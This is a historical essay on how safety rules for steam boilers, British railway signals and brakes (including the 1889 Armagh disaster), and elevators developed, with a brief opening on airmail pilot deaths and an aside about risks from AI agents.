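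The national trend is better evidence, because a careful owner who takes out insurance improves the insurers' record but leaves the national total unchanged. From 1870 to 1885 the number of explosions a year fell from 66 to 38 and deaths fell from 82 to 33, while the use of steam kept growing. The spread of insurance could account for a fall of roughly the right size. Suppose a fifth of boilers were insured around 1870, with a rate of 2 per 10,000, and the rest had a rate of 7. The national rate would be

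0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.

By the 1880s about half of Britain's boilers were insured. If neither group's rate had changed, the national rate would have been

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5,

which is close to the 4.9 in the table. But boilers were improving in those years too. Makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865 and took up machine riveting in the 1870s. The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 also gave owners more reason to be careful. Bartrip lists these explanations without choosing among them.

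Fressoz credits the insurers' inspections with reducing the risk, but Bartrip says that voluntary inspection never controlled explosions because too many owners stayed out of it. They disagree partly because Bartrip relies on evidence from 1870, when fewer than one boiler in five had an inspector. Inspection probably contributed to the later fall, but it is impossible to tell from the figures how much.

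Parliament did little about boiler safety until late in the century. A parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, partly from fear that owners would feel less responsible for safety. Its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. Parliament passed the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 only after a run of serious explosions, ending with one at Batley that killed sixteen people. The Act let the Board of Trade investigate explosions whether or not anyone had died, and the Board published annual reports on its inquiries. Inspection was still not compulsory, and Fressoz dates the first British regulations for factory boilers to 1902.

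### Why the Hartford company had so little effect

American businessmen copied the British insurers early, founding the Hartford company in 1866. It was the only boiler insurer in the American market for the next seventeen years. According to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, the company's own account, its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing and maintaining boilers. Yet in the 1880s American boilers were still exploding at about four times the British rate.

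The company reached too few boilers. In April 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that it had 2,500 under its care. Fressoz says it failed to attract customers as European inspection schemes did. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an insurance paper from the company's fiftieth year, suggests some reasons. It gives an early example of a plant with two boilers that would have paid $40 a year, or $20 per boiler. The first British insurer charged £1, several times less at the exchange rates of the day. The American policy paid out more after an explosion, but a British owner who mainly wanted the inspection could get it cheaply by taking out a token policy.

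Distance made the problem worse by raising the cost of inspection. Inspection used about half of the premiums, and an inspector travelling through the South and West got much less done than one in the crowded North. The boilers that most needed a visit were often the most expensive to reach. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, more than any other group, and Fitch blames this partly on poor care and management.

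He also blames a national spirit of "hustle" and the unusually fast growth of American industry. Fast growth may well have put inexperienced people in charge of many boilers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Germany was also industrialising quickly and, by Fressoz's account, had about as many boilers as the United States.

Inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915, 22,077 of them dangerous, according to a tally that Fitch reprints. He gives no explosion rate for insured American boilers, so we can't tell whether they exploded as rarely as the British ones. But the company couldn't make owners buy policies, and those without one had no national standard to meet unless they ran steamboats. In 1880 a boiler exploded somewhere in the country about every two days, and 25 years later there was still no national code for boilers on land.

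### Brockton and the ASME code

On 20 March 1905 the chief engineer of the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, connected an old reserve boiler he distrusted to help heat the building. It exploded shortly before eight in the morning and tore through the four-storey wooden factory, which collapsed and caught fire with workers trapped inside. The disaster killed 58 people and injured about 150. Boiler explosions had killed more than four times as many Americans in 1880, but mostly one or two at a time.

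According to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an American safety organisation, two years of legislative work gave the state a Board of Boiler Rules with authority over how people built, repaired and maintained boilers. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives a slightly different account, in which the society assembled the five-member board and the legislature then endorsed the board's short set of rules. Among other things, the rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch.

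The Massachusetts rules led to a national code, so that manufacturers could work to the same standard in every state. ASME produced the first edition in 1914, though the National Board dates the national rules to 1915. Engineers already knew before the Brockton explosion that boilers required standards. ASME's members were discussing uniform boiler tests by 1885, and the French thickness formula was 77 years old when the Brockton factory exploded. Frequent small accidents had given Americans ample warning and led to some of the remedies, but these became law only after a disaster, long after steam power had spread.

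The code had legal force only where a state adopted it. South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law, in 2005, after nineteen failed bills in thirty years. Supporters struggled for years to show legislators that the state's boilers were dangerous, because without a boiler law nobody had to report the accidents. While the twentieth bill was before the legislature, a boiler explosion in Columbia killed Tommy Jarvis, an operator, and his family lobbied for the bill. The governor let it become law without signing it.

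## Why did British railways need the Armagh disaster to make signals and brakes compulsory?

Britain's railway inspectors could recommend safety equipment, but they could not make an existing railway install it. Most companies adopted safer signalling anyway, and by the late 1880s it covered most of the network. Better brakes spread more slowly, because companies disagreed about which kind to buy and ministers kept putting off a law. On 12 June 1889 part of an excursion train ran away near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, and killed 78 people. An automatic brake would almost certainly have held it. Seventy-nine days later Parliament gave the government power to order such brakes.

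### Three ways to prevent a collision

On early lines, station staff kept trains apart by letting the second leave a fixed number of minutes after the first, even if the first had broken down around the next bend. The block system prevents these rear-end collisions by keeping trains apart by distance. The line is divided into sections, and signalmen admit only one train at a time to each. They hold the next train until a colleague at the far end telegraphs that the section is clear.

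Interlocking guards against a signalman's mistakes at junctions and sidings. It links the signal levers to the levers for the points, the movable rails that send a train from one track to another. The signalman then can't clear a signal until he has set the points for that route, and he can't clear signals for two conflicting routes at once.

A continuous brake acts on every vehicle from a single control. Without one, the driver could brake only his engine and tender and had to rely on guards to screw down hand brakes elsewhere in the train. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, has an MP's 1879 account of one such train. It was travelling at 40 miles an hour and had 1,500 yards' warning of a 30-yard gap in the track, but still ran into the gap at six miles an hour. Four men had applied the brakes at four different times, so some of the tyres were hot afterwards, some lukewarm and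 some cold.

The simple vacuum brake was continuous but not automatic. The driver applied the brakes by sucking air out of a pipe that ran the length of the train, and if the pipe came apart, air rushed in and released them. ekeving.se's *The Vacuum Automatic Brake* explains that in the automatic version, letting air into the pipe applies the brakes and drawing it out releases them, so a train that breaks in two stops itself. The American inventor George Westinghouse got the same result with compressed air, using a loss of pressure to apply the brakes.

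### Inspectors who could not give orders

Parliament set up the Railway Inspectorate in 1840 under the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. Its inspectors were independent, since they neither built nor ran the railways. One of their first cases was an accident at Howden in Yorkshire that August, when an iron casting fell off a wagon and derailed the carriages behind it, killing five passengers. The chief inspector found that someone had tied the casting down badly.

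A Hansard debate of May 1888 sets out the powers of the Board of Trade's railway inspectors. They could inspect a railway at any time and investigate accidents, and the Board published their findings. The Board could also delay the opening of a new line until the company met its requirements. Once the line was open, the Board could only give advice. Joseph Chamberlain, when he was president of the Board, found a way round this with one run-down Scottish railway that needed Parliament to pass a bill. He threatened to oppose every bill the company brought until it improved the line.

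Between 1870 and 1876 the inspectors investigated 1,234 accidents and judged that efficient brakes could have prevented 952 of them or made them less serious. A Royal Commission on railway accidents, appointed in 1874, also ran braking trials. Until then, drivers and guards had only guessed at their stopping distances. In the trials, an ordinary express travelling at 45 to 48 miles an hour needed 800 to 1,200 yards to stop, which surprised railway officials. In 1877 the Commission recommended a law requiring every train to be able to stop within 500 yards.

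The Board complained about weak brakes in a circular to the companies in 1858. In August 1877 it sent another, setting out the conditions a brake should meet, including that it should apply itself in an accident. The minister confirmed in Hansard in 1888 that this circular had gone to small companies as well as large ones, but that the Board had no power to make them adopt any particular brake.

But the Board could embarrass them. Under laws of 1873 and 1878, companies had to report how far they had adopted block working, interlocking and continuous brakes. Francis Channing, an MP who campaigned for railway safety, called these returns untrustworthy in another debate recorded in Hansard. He had a good example in the Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway, which reported that it used the block system. In September 1887, when crowds were travelling to the Doncaster races, the company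 suspended the system and posted men with flags along the line instead. One of its trains then ran into another company's train at Hexthorpe, just outside Doncaster.

### How far the companies had gone

In the same May 1888 debate, the president of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, gave figures for the whole United Kingdom.

| Remedy | Earlier share | Share in 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| Double-track line under the block system | 49% (1873) | 93% |
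| Points and signals interlocked | 39% (1873) | 89% |
| Engines with a brake that fully met the 1877 conditions | 12% (1880) | 54% |
| Carriages with a brake that fully met the 1877 conditions | 7% (1880) | 59% |

Safer signalling had therefore spread over most of the existing network without a law requiring it. Tennant, a railway director, told the Commons in 1879 that the companies had disliked these improvements at first and adopted them mainly because the Board kept pressing. Another MP pointed out that accidents from faulty points and signals had fallen sharply over the previous six years, while accidents from poor brakes had increased. This is good evidence that people can learn from ordinary accidents when somebody competent investigates them and publishes the results. But most of the learning came after railways were in wide use, and by the late 1870s passengers were already making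 about 600 million journeys a year.

Hicks Beach also compared passenger deaths with journeys. In 1874 one passenger died for every 5.5 million journeys, counting only deaths from causes outside the passenger's control. In 1886 it was one for every 90.5 million, an apparent fall of 94 percent. The comparison is flattering, because 1874 was a bad year and 1886 a very good one, with only eight such deaths. Eight deaths at that rate imply about 724 million journeys. If Armagh had happened in 1886, the rate would have been

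724 million / (8 + 78) ≈ one death per 8.4 million journeys,

which is not much better than in 1874. Injuries are a steadier guide because there were far more of them. The rate fell from one injury per 296,000 journeys in 1874 to one per 1,179,000 in 1886. Adding Armagh's 260 injured to the 1886 total gives about one per 830,000, which is still nearly three times better than in 1874. So travel had become safer, but by much less than the death figures suggest.

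Some companies were also far behind the national averages. On 15 July 1889, a month after Armagh, an MP asked whether the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, which had run the excursion, used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach said yes and added that none of the company's engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements.

### Why brakes took longer than signals

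In 1881, four years after the circular, only seven of the ninety companies had adopted brakes that met its conditions, as the minister confirmed in Hansard. Some directors rejected the principle of self-acting brakes. The chairman of the London and North Western, which carried about a tenth of the country's passengers, said that no man in his senses would risk a train with one. The company kept fitting brakes that did not meet the conditions.

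Other directors in the 1879 debate accepted the principle but wanted to wait. One of them, Colonel Makins, said that even the best brakes sometimes failed and that the Westinghouse brake had failed in ways that could have been serious. He put the cost of fitting his company's vehicles at £75,000 to £80,000, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year for upkeep, and didn't want to spend it on a brake he might have to replace. He also expected patent holders to double their prices if Parliament forced companies to buy. Tennant recalled an 1868 Act that required a means of communication between passengers and crew. The Board approved one system and the railways adopted it, but the Board then withdrew its approval and the Act became a dead letter.

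The Board had set out what a brake must do and left the choice of brake to the companies. The last of these warnings was a fair one against having officials choose a device, but it did not apply here. Waiting also did not keep the companies from buying the wrong brake, since many were already paying for brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions.

American railways had fitted continuous brakes to passenger trains faster than British ones. By 1879, according to William Baxter, the MP who opened that debate, three quarters of passenger vehicles in the United States had them, nine or ten years after railways there began using them. He said that American companies expected the brakes to pay for themselves in two or three years by preventing losses, and that crews refused to work trains without them. American railways also needed brakes more, because most of their lines were unfenced and,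 according to Tennant, they lacked Britain's block signals. If all this is right, self-interest could get brakes fitted without a law, but it was weaker in Britain, where good signalling already prevented many collisions.

British railway companies had many warnings before Armagh. In July 1884 a Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire train broke apart near Penistone, and because its brakes were not automatic, nothing slowed the loose carriages. In September 1886 the same kind of brake contributed to a collision with a runaway train at Penistone, which injured 23 people. The inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, complained that the company had done nothing about automatic brakes since the first accident. In a collision at Hexthorpe a year later, the couplings parted and the brakes came off, so about 200 tons of train ran into the carriages ahead a second time. The London and North Western had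 a near miss at Birmingham when a train parted on a slope, then an almost identical accident at the same station within six months.

In 1888 Hicks Beach still argued that the Board should not take over the companies' duty to run their lines safely. He said that bad publicity, damages and lost custom would punish a careless railway more than any penalty Parliament could impose. A similar argument had helped to defeat compulsory boiler inspection in 1871. Channing had already told the House when he opened the debate that compensation came to less than 1 percent of the companies' spending. He had also complained that the authorities prosecuted drivers and guards after accidents but never directors.

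Hicks Beach promised in May 1888 to bring in a bill on some of these points. According to Hansard, by June he had no hope of doing so that session, and on 5 March 1889 he told Channing that other subjects had to come first.

### The runaway at Armagh

*Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, Hutchinson's Board of Trade report of 8 July, describes a Sunday school excursion that was taking about 940 people, most of them children, from Armagh to the seaside. The train had 15 vehicles, although the railway had chosen the engine to pull 13. The driver, Thomas McGrath, had been a driver for only two years and had never driven on that line. He objected to the extra load, but the station-master replied that other drivers didn't grumble. James Elliott, the company clerk in charge of the excursion, wanted a second engine to push the train up the hill outside Armagh, but dropped the idea when McGrath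 said he could manage without it.

The train left at 10.15 and stalled at 10.33, about 200 yards from the top of a 1 in 75 slope. The next train from Armagh could have pushed it over the summit. Elliott decided instead to divide the train, take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. He thought this would save time, but Hutchinson calculated that it would have saved almost none.

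The excursion train had a simple vacuum brake on every vehicle. When a porter disconnected the pipe to divide the train, the brakes on the rear ten vehicles released, leaving only some stones under the wheels and a hand brake in the last carriage to hold them.

The weights in the report show how little margin this left. The ten vehicles and their passengers weighed about 125 tonnes. On a slope of 1 in 75, the downhill pull was

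125 / 75 ≈ 1.7 tonnes.

The hand brake acted on four of the last carriage's six wheels, which carried roughly 7.4 tonnes. To hold the train by themselves, those wheels had to grip the rails with a force equal to 1.7 / 7.4, or about 23 percent, of the load on them. That is close to the limit for a metal wheel on a dry rail. With the vacuum brakes on in all ten vehicles, the figure would have been about 2 percent. (Friction elsewhere in the train would have helped a little in both cases.)

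As McGrath started the front part, his engine rolled back a foot or so and bumped the rear part. Its ten vehicles crushed the stones the guard had been placing on the track and began to move. The guard climbed back in and tried to tighten the brake with the help of two passengers, but it would turn no further. The carriages ran about a mile and a half downhill and reached perhaps 40 miles an hour. They hit the next train on an embankment 46 feet high. Its driver had seen them coming and had almost stopped.

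Hutchinson counted 78 dead, 22 of them aged 15 or under. Some accounts give 80, possibly because they include people who died after his report. The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* puts the toll at 88, without explaining the difference.

Hutchinson repeated the journey with a similar train and an experienced driver, and the engine climbed the hill easily. When he divided the train near the top and bumped the rear part, the hand brake held it. He concluded that at Armagh the guard had not fully applied the brake, or that a passenger had turned the handle the wrong way while the guard was outside. He blamed Elliott most, for dividing the train without testing the brake and for calling the guard away from it. A jury could not agree about Elliott, and he was acquitted at a retrial.

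An automatic brake would have prevented the accident despite these mistakes, because disconnecting the pipe would have put the brakes on. The block system would have made the collision less violent. The line had opened in 1864, before the Board required the block system on new railways, so staff still relied on a ten-minute interval between passenger trains. They kept to this rule, sending the second train more than 20 minutes after the first. Under the block system, the second train would have been standing in Armagh station, and the carriages would have lost some speed on level track before they reached it.

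### What the 1889 Act changed

Six days after the accident, Hicks Beach told the Commons that he would consider a bill that session if Hutchinson found that an automatic brake would have made the difference. According to the same exchange in Hansard, 18 percent of the rolling stock in England and 40 percent in Scotland had no continuous brake. Another 22 percent in England had one that did not meet the Board's conditions.

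Hicks Beach read out Hutchinson's finding when he asked the Commons to support the bill on 2 August, as Hansard records. Hutchinson knew that a new law might depend on his verdict, which could have tempted him to overstate the case, but his conclusion follows from how the two brakes work.

Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* dates the Act to 30 August. Under its first section, which is also in the Irish Statute Book, the Board could order a company to adopt the block system on passenger lines, interlock its points and signals, and use continuous brakes on passenger trains, all by a fixed date. The brake had to

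- act instantly, with both the driver and the guards able to apply it;
- apply itself if its continuity failed;
- work on every vehicle in the train;
- be in regular daily use;
- consist of durable materials that were easy to maintain.

The Board had to consider how much traffic a line carried and hear from the company before giving an order. Parliament did not specify a type of brake, and the government's spokesman in the Lords said, according to Hansard, that several brakes already in regular use met all five conditions. Companies could raise new loans to pay for the work, though the Earl of Morley presumed that only small and very poor railways would need them.

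The *Oxford Companion to British Railway History*, quoted in The Irish Times, says that the companies complied grudgingly and that serious accidents from inadequate braking then stopped. The Act was not the only cause, since brakes were already spreading. Between 1880 and 1887 the share of carriages that met the conditions rose by about 7 percentage points a year, and at that pace all of them would have met the conditions by about 1893. But the companies that had not yet changed were the most reluctant, and the Great Northern of Ireland had not even begun, so the Act probably made the most difference to those companies' passengers.

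The accidents at Penistone and Hexthorpe had not been enough to get a law passed. Armagh was deadlier, and an inspector could say plainly that one device would have prevented it. A law was also easier to pass than in 1877, because most English rolling stock already had the brake and fewer companies had anything to lose from a requirement.

### The workers who died one at a time

Armagh led to much less protection for railway workers, who were in far more danger than passengers. Shunters moved wagons around yards and often had to step between them to join or separate them. In 1886, an ordinary year, shunting accidents injured 1,168 railway workers and killed 119, more than the number of deaths Hutchinson counted at Armagh.

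Walter M'Laren, the MP for the railway town of Crewe, told the Commons in 1888 that shunting had killed 1,075 men in the seven years to 1885, out of about 14,000 who did such work at any one time. If both figures are right, the yearly death rate was

1,075 / (7 × 14,000) ≈ 1.1 percent,

or about one man in 90. Being squeezed between the buffers accounted for 244 of the deaths.

Workers already had a cheap remedy for these accidents, the coupling pole, which let them hook or unhook wagons without going between them. The Midland Railway had tested it successfully in 1886, but many companies did nothing. M'Laren said the companies blamed the accidents on the men's carelessness and that no court had made them pay compensation for any of these deaths. Hicks Beach replied that there was not yet enough agreement on one method for the Board to impose it.

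Hicks Beach's first bill after Armagh included improved couplings. According to Hansard, he offered on 23 July to remove those clauses because of "very large and persistent opposition". M'Laren blamed this opposition more on private owners of railway wagons than on the railway companies. Hansard also records that when another MP objected that the bill would not be worth having without the clauses, Hicks Beach withdrew it. He then brought in the shorter bill that became law. Coupling accidents were frequent, officially recorded and at least partly preventable, but they killed men one at a time, and Parliament postponed action on them.

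American freight workers faced the same danger between the cars, and brakemen also had to walk along the roofs of moving trains to turn hand brakes. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railways that carried goods between states to use couplers that locked on impact, so that workers no longer had to go between the cars. Trains also needed enough power brakes for the driver to control their speed without brakemen. Congress passed the Act in response to a long series of individual deaths rather than a single disaster like Armagh. Small accidents could therefore lead to a safety law, but by then American railways already crossed the continent.

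## Did elevators have to be safe before people would ride in them?

People had to believe that the car would not fall, but they worried much less about the open shaft and the gap at the doorway, which killed far more people than falling cars did. In the usual story, nobody trusted elevators until Elisha Otis, a mechanic from Yonkers, New York, demonstrated a safety brake in 1854, and tall buildings followed. This is plausible because an elevator's rider bears the risk, can see it and can take the stairs instead, so a builder who wants customers has to remove the danger first. If the story were right, elevators would be a better precedent for the optimists than boilers or railways, because the safety practice would have come before elevators spread.

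### Two ways to stop a falling car

Otis made his brake from a flat steel cart spring, which he fixed to the top of the platform. The pull of the rope kept the spring bent. If the rope broke, the spring flattened and its ends caught in notches along the guide rails. The platform dropped only a few inches, according to *Lifted*, Bernard's (2014) cultural history of the elevator.

In *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935*, the architectural historian Lee Gray quotes Albert Betteley, a Boston engineer who described two weaknesses of such brakes in 1859. If the machinery failed instead of the rope, the rope could run out with the car still hanging from it, which might keep the spring bent and the brake off. A broken rope could also drag against something and hold the brake off until the car was moving too fast for the notches to stop it.

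Something similar happened in a New York factory on 1 February 1861, about two weeks after Otis got his patent. Workers had replaced the rope on one of his elevators without securing it properly. The rope came loose at the fifth floor, and the brake did not catch until the second floor. The shock killed an employee on the platform and injured one of the factory's owners, Nazaire Struelens, who was standing nearby. Otis blamed a bent frame and said he had never guaranteed that elevators were perfectly safe.

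The speed of a freely falling car is

speed = √(2 × g × distance fallen),

where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. After three inches the car is moving at 4 feet per second. If the factory's storeys were 12 feet high, a free fall of three storeys would have brought it to 48 feet per second, or about 33 miles an hour.

In 1865 Otis's son Charles patented a brake that responded to the car's speed. The moving car turned a flyball governor at the top of the shaft. This is a spindle with two weights on hinged arms, which swing outward and upward as it spins faster. In the simplest kind, the weights hang below the hinge by a height of

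h = g / ω²,

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute, h is about 25 centimetres, and at 85 turns it is about 12. The position of the weights therefore indicates the speed, and the builder can set them to apply the brake when the car goes too fast, whether or not the rope has broken. In 1897 Charles Pratt patented a version in which the governor released clamps under the car. The clamps gripped smooth steel guide rails, which had come into use a few years earlier.

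### What Otis did at the Crystal Palace

Otis's famous demonstration did take place. On 30 May 1854 the *New York Tribune* reported that he was riding up and down on his platform at the Crystal Palace exhibition and occasionally cutting the rope. A British trade journal also described it in July. Gray, who reviewed this evidence in Elevator World's *Elisha Otis’ “Improved Elevator”*, found no proof that Otis called out "All safe, gentlemen, all safe", as most histories say, or that the showman P. T. Barnum paid him to perform.

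Few people seem to have noticed Otis's demonstration. Bernard points out that the *New York Times* covered the exhibition almost daily but never mentioned him. Until the early twentieth century, writers usually credited the first passenger elevator to another man, Otis Tufts of Boston. Then in 1911 Charles Otis published an account of his father's life that centred on the demonstration. By then the family firm had absorbed its fourteen leading American competitors, and its version became the standard one. Bernard thinks the best-known picture of the scene, which shows an astonished crowd, dates from 1978.

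The brake was not new either. Elevator World's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2* describes a very similar one that George Prior designed for British mines in 1807. The US Patent Office cited Prior's brake against Otis in 1860. Mine owners had good reason to want such a brake. Elevator World's *The Other Otis Legend* reproduces mining statistics from 1848 in which failed ropes and chains caused 89 of 415 deaths. But most miners could not refuse to ride without losing their jobs.

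### Did fear hold elevators back?

Some people rode in elevators long before 1854. A lift in a cotton mill at Belper, in Derbyshire, carried workers as well as goods from about 1804. The Bunker Hill Monument in Boston, built in 1842, had a steam elevator that held six visitors.

Otis's early sales don't suggest that many buyers had been waiting for a safety brake. He got one order in his first seven months. An advertisement of December 1859 listed 118 elevators sold in eleven states, or roughly 20 a year. He also claimed in the advertisement that broken ropes on other makers' hoists had killed ten men in New York within four years, and that none had died on his. If so, many businesses were still using hoists that could fall. But these were mostly goods hoists, bought by employers for their workers to use, so they are a poor test of whether fear kept people from riding.

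Passenger elevators are a better test, but the evidence about the first ones is thin. Bernard says that Otis installed one in the Haughwout store in New York in 1857 and that the owners removed it three years later because the public refused to accept it. Gray found no published account of Otis installing any passenger elevator in those years. If Bernard is right, shoppers were wary enough to take the stairs even though the elevator had a working brake.

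Tufts did better by getting rid of the rope. In 1859 he installed elevators in two hotels, one in New York and one in Philadelphia. An iron screw as tall as the shaft ran through the middle of each car, and steam power turned the screw to raise or lower the car. He wrote in his patent that experience had led him to trust ropes and chains less and less. He also enclosed the car to protect passengers from the shaft. The machine was slow and so expensive that nobody ordered a third, but crowds came to ride the first two, and both stayed in service into the 1870s. This is probably the best evidence that riders' fear could make safety profitable.

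Evidence from Europe also gives some support to the idea that safety had to come first. Passenger elevators were almost unknown there until makers showed a hydraulic type at the Paris exhibition of 1867. Its car stood on a piston that water pressure pushed up from below, so it did not hang from anything. France soon adopted it. But Germany had few passenger elevators until the 1890s, even though the safe type was available, so fear cannot have been the only obstacle. American hotels installed elevators before the best brakes were available. Elevators were standard in the large East Coast hotels by the early 1860s, before Charles Otis patented his governor.

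The difference between passenger and freight elevators also suggests that safety depended on who the riders were. In *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (Elevator World, 2019), Gray writes that passenger elevators gained enclosed cars, doors, trained operators and new safety devices in that period, while the open freight platform hardly changed. Hotel guests and office tenants could take their business elsewhere, but warehouse workers usually could not. (Employers often forbade workers to ride on freight platforms, but many did so anyway.) Fear protects people only when those at risk are customers or can drive customers away, and this may not be true of the people AI agents put at risk.

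Even passengers lost some of this power as elevators spread. Before elevators, few buildings had more than six storeys, because tenants would not climb any higher. By about 1875 New York had eleven-storey buildings, and when the 55-storey Woolworth Building opened in 1913, a German commentator estimated that walking to the top would take three quarters of an hour. People who worked on the upper floors had to use the elevator, even if its doors were dangerous.

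### Deaths at the shaft door

Struelens recovered from the accident of February 1861, but he died in March when he slipped while reaching for the elevator's control rope and fell down the unguarded shaft. By the early twentieth century, deaths like his far outnumbered deaths in falling cars. The figures below cover freight and passenger elevators. They come from coroners' records that Oakes and Dickinson collected for the US Bureau of Standards and reported in *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks* (1921).

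| Cause of death | Manhattan, 1907–18 | Cook County (Chicago), Dec. 1904 – March 1916 |
|---|---|---|
| Fell down the shaft | 292 | 169 |
| Crushed between the car and the floor, wall or door frame | 335 | 152 |
| All other causes | 94 | 80 |
| Total | 721 | 401 |

Falls and crushing accounted for 87 percent of the deaths in Manhattan and 80 percent in Cook County. Falling elevators killed 24 people in Cook County, or 6 percent of the total. Brakes may partly explain that low share, since by then there were far more cars that could have fallen.

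Nobody knows how many trips people took, so nobody can calculate an accident rate per trip. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* reports that Chicago's health department counted an average of 13 elevator deaths a year in the 1880s and 17 a year from 1901 to 1905. The city's population more than tripled between 1880 and 1900, so the risk per resident seems to have fallen even though deaths rose. But the coroner's total for the county works out to about 35 a year from late 1904, which suggests that the health department missed many deaths. Oakes and Dickinson also had agencies search newspapers across the country, and found 971 deaths between January 1913 and July 1918, or about 175 a year. That must also be too low, since Manhattan alone averaged 60 a year.

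Officials often blamed the victim. When Frank Parkhurst died in Chicago's Reliance Building in 1906, the coroner reported that he had tried to board before the gates closed. According to a newspaper account that Gray quotes, Parkhurst saw the seventh-floor doors half open and stepped through, but the car was one floor below. He fell onto its roof, and the moving car crushed him against the wall. The newspaper account suggests that the door was faulty and could have been fixed, but the coroner attributed the death only to Parkhurst's behavior.

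Some safety devices caused accidents of their own. Factories put gates across their shafts, but these usually covered only the lower half of the opening. Workers leaned over the gates to look down for the car and were sometimes hit by it coming from above. Other factories fitted hatches that closed the shaft at each floor. People walked across the hatches, and a rising elevator could throw them off or trap them against a wall.

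### Interlocks

The remedy for most of these deaths was the door interlock, which Betteley first patented in 1859. It applies railway interlocking to elevators. In the version Oakes and Dickinson recommended, the car cannot start until the landing door is shut and locked, and nobody can open the door from the landing while the car passes. A cheaper device, the electric contact, stops the car from moving while the door is open but does not lock the door. Owners who used contacts had to rely on ordinary latches, and Oakes and Dickinson found 30 percent of the latches they examined out of order.

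They estimated that good interlocks could prevent 73.8 percent of elevator deaths among the public and 54 percent among industrial workers. These are upper limits, because the estimates include every fall from a landing and every crushing at a door as preventable. In practice, interlocks broke down and operators switched them off. On 43 elevators in uptown New York, the interlocks were working properly at only 45 percent of landings. At another 29 percent, the only problem was that operators had left the emergency switch on, which disabled the interlock.

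New York City did not require interlocks, so its buildings show what owners installed without a law. In a sample of downtown blocks, which had many large office buildings, 36 percent of landings had an interlock or a contact, and only two of those 1,926 devices were defective. In the uptown sample, the share was 7.5 percent, and more than a fifth of the devices did not work. Commercial pressure could produce reliable equipment in expensive buildings, but sixty years after Betteley's patent, most landings in both samples still had neither device.

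Philadelphia required interlocks on passenger elevators but not on freight elevators. In 1918 its passenger elevators killed four people, only one of whom was a passenger, and its freight elevators killed nineteen. Oakes and Dickinson considered this a remarkable tribute to the law. The comparison overstates the effect of interlocks, since freight elevators were more dangerous in other ways, but one passenger death in a year is very low for a city of that size.

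### City inspectors and the 1921 code

Chicago created the office of elevator inspector in January 1879, mainly to keep people from falling down shafts and fires from spreading through them. According to Elevator World's *Elevator Maintenance and Inspection*, the inspector had to visit every six months and could take an unsafe elevator out of service, but the ordinance did not require him to check the ropes or brakes. Philadelphia added two elevator inspectors to its boiler inspection bureau in 1894. In 1899 Prussia went further and had its inspectors test each safety device with the car fully loaded and descending at its top permitted speed. The brake had to grip before the car had fallen 25 centimetres.

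San Francisco, Boston and New York adopted elevator regulations between 1911 and 1914, after buildings had grown taller and elevators faster. ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021) says that these local rules were inconsistent with one another and drew mostly on field experience and accident reports. Manufacturers wrote their own national code in 1917. During the First World War, the Bureau of Standards drafted elevator rules for navy yards, arsenals and explosives plants, then joined ASME to prepare a code for general use.

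ASME published the elevator safety code in 1921, seven years after its boiler code. The name A17, which engineers still use, dates from the second edition in 1925. According to Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 1*, the committee in charge was concerned with protecting industrial workers and had no members from the elevator industry, though elevator companies helped draft the code. The most disputed question was how to protect the landing doors, which is why Oakes and Dickinson carried out their survey. The code called for quarterly inspections of passenger elevators and half-yearly inspections of freight elevators. Like the boiler code, it had no legal force until a state or city adopted it.

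These histories mention no disaster on the scale of Brockton or Armagh that led to the national elevator code. A single elevator accident could hardly have killed that many people, since a car holds only a few. Engineers did learn from hundreds of separate deaths, as the optimists would expect, but they wrote the code decades after elevators had spread through American cities.

Later equipment brought new dangers. In the 1920s builders introduced landing doors that closed automatically and could hit passengers. In 1931 two Westinghouse engineers patented a system that reopened the doors when someone interrupted a beam of light across the doorway.

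Elevators now kill an average of 12 passengers and 14 workers a year in the United States, according to *Elevator Accident Statistics* (2024), an article by the law firm Miller & Hine. The total is about a seventh of the yearly number that Oakes and Dickinson found in newspapers, though the country now has more than three times as many people. Assuming a round figure of one million elevators, about one passenger dies each year for every 80,000 elevators. Besides repair crews, the workers at risk include people who clean shafts, rescue passengers from stalled cars or do construction work near open shafts, according to McCann and Zaleski's *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators*.

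## How did the deaths of airmail pilots shape the regulation of flying?

The deaths shaped regulation mostly by leading to methods that regulators could copy. Forty-three people died working for the US Air Mail Service between 1918 and 1927, 29 of them by the middle of 1921. Over the next four years the death rate was about an eighth of what it had been, and this drop came before Congress passed the first federal law on flying in 1926. The push for that law came mainly from aircraft makers and would-be airlines, who wanted a market. The law still came at an earlier stage of the technology's spread than the American rules for boilers and elevators, since hardly anyone yet travelled by air.

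### Flying to a timetable

The Post Office wanted airmail to show investors that commercial flying was possible. Army pilots flew the first route, between New York and Washington, from 15 May 1918, and the Post Office took over in August with its own pilots. Airmail service reached Chicago in 1919 and San Francisco in 1920, according to USPS's *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928*.

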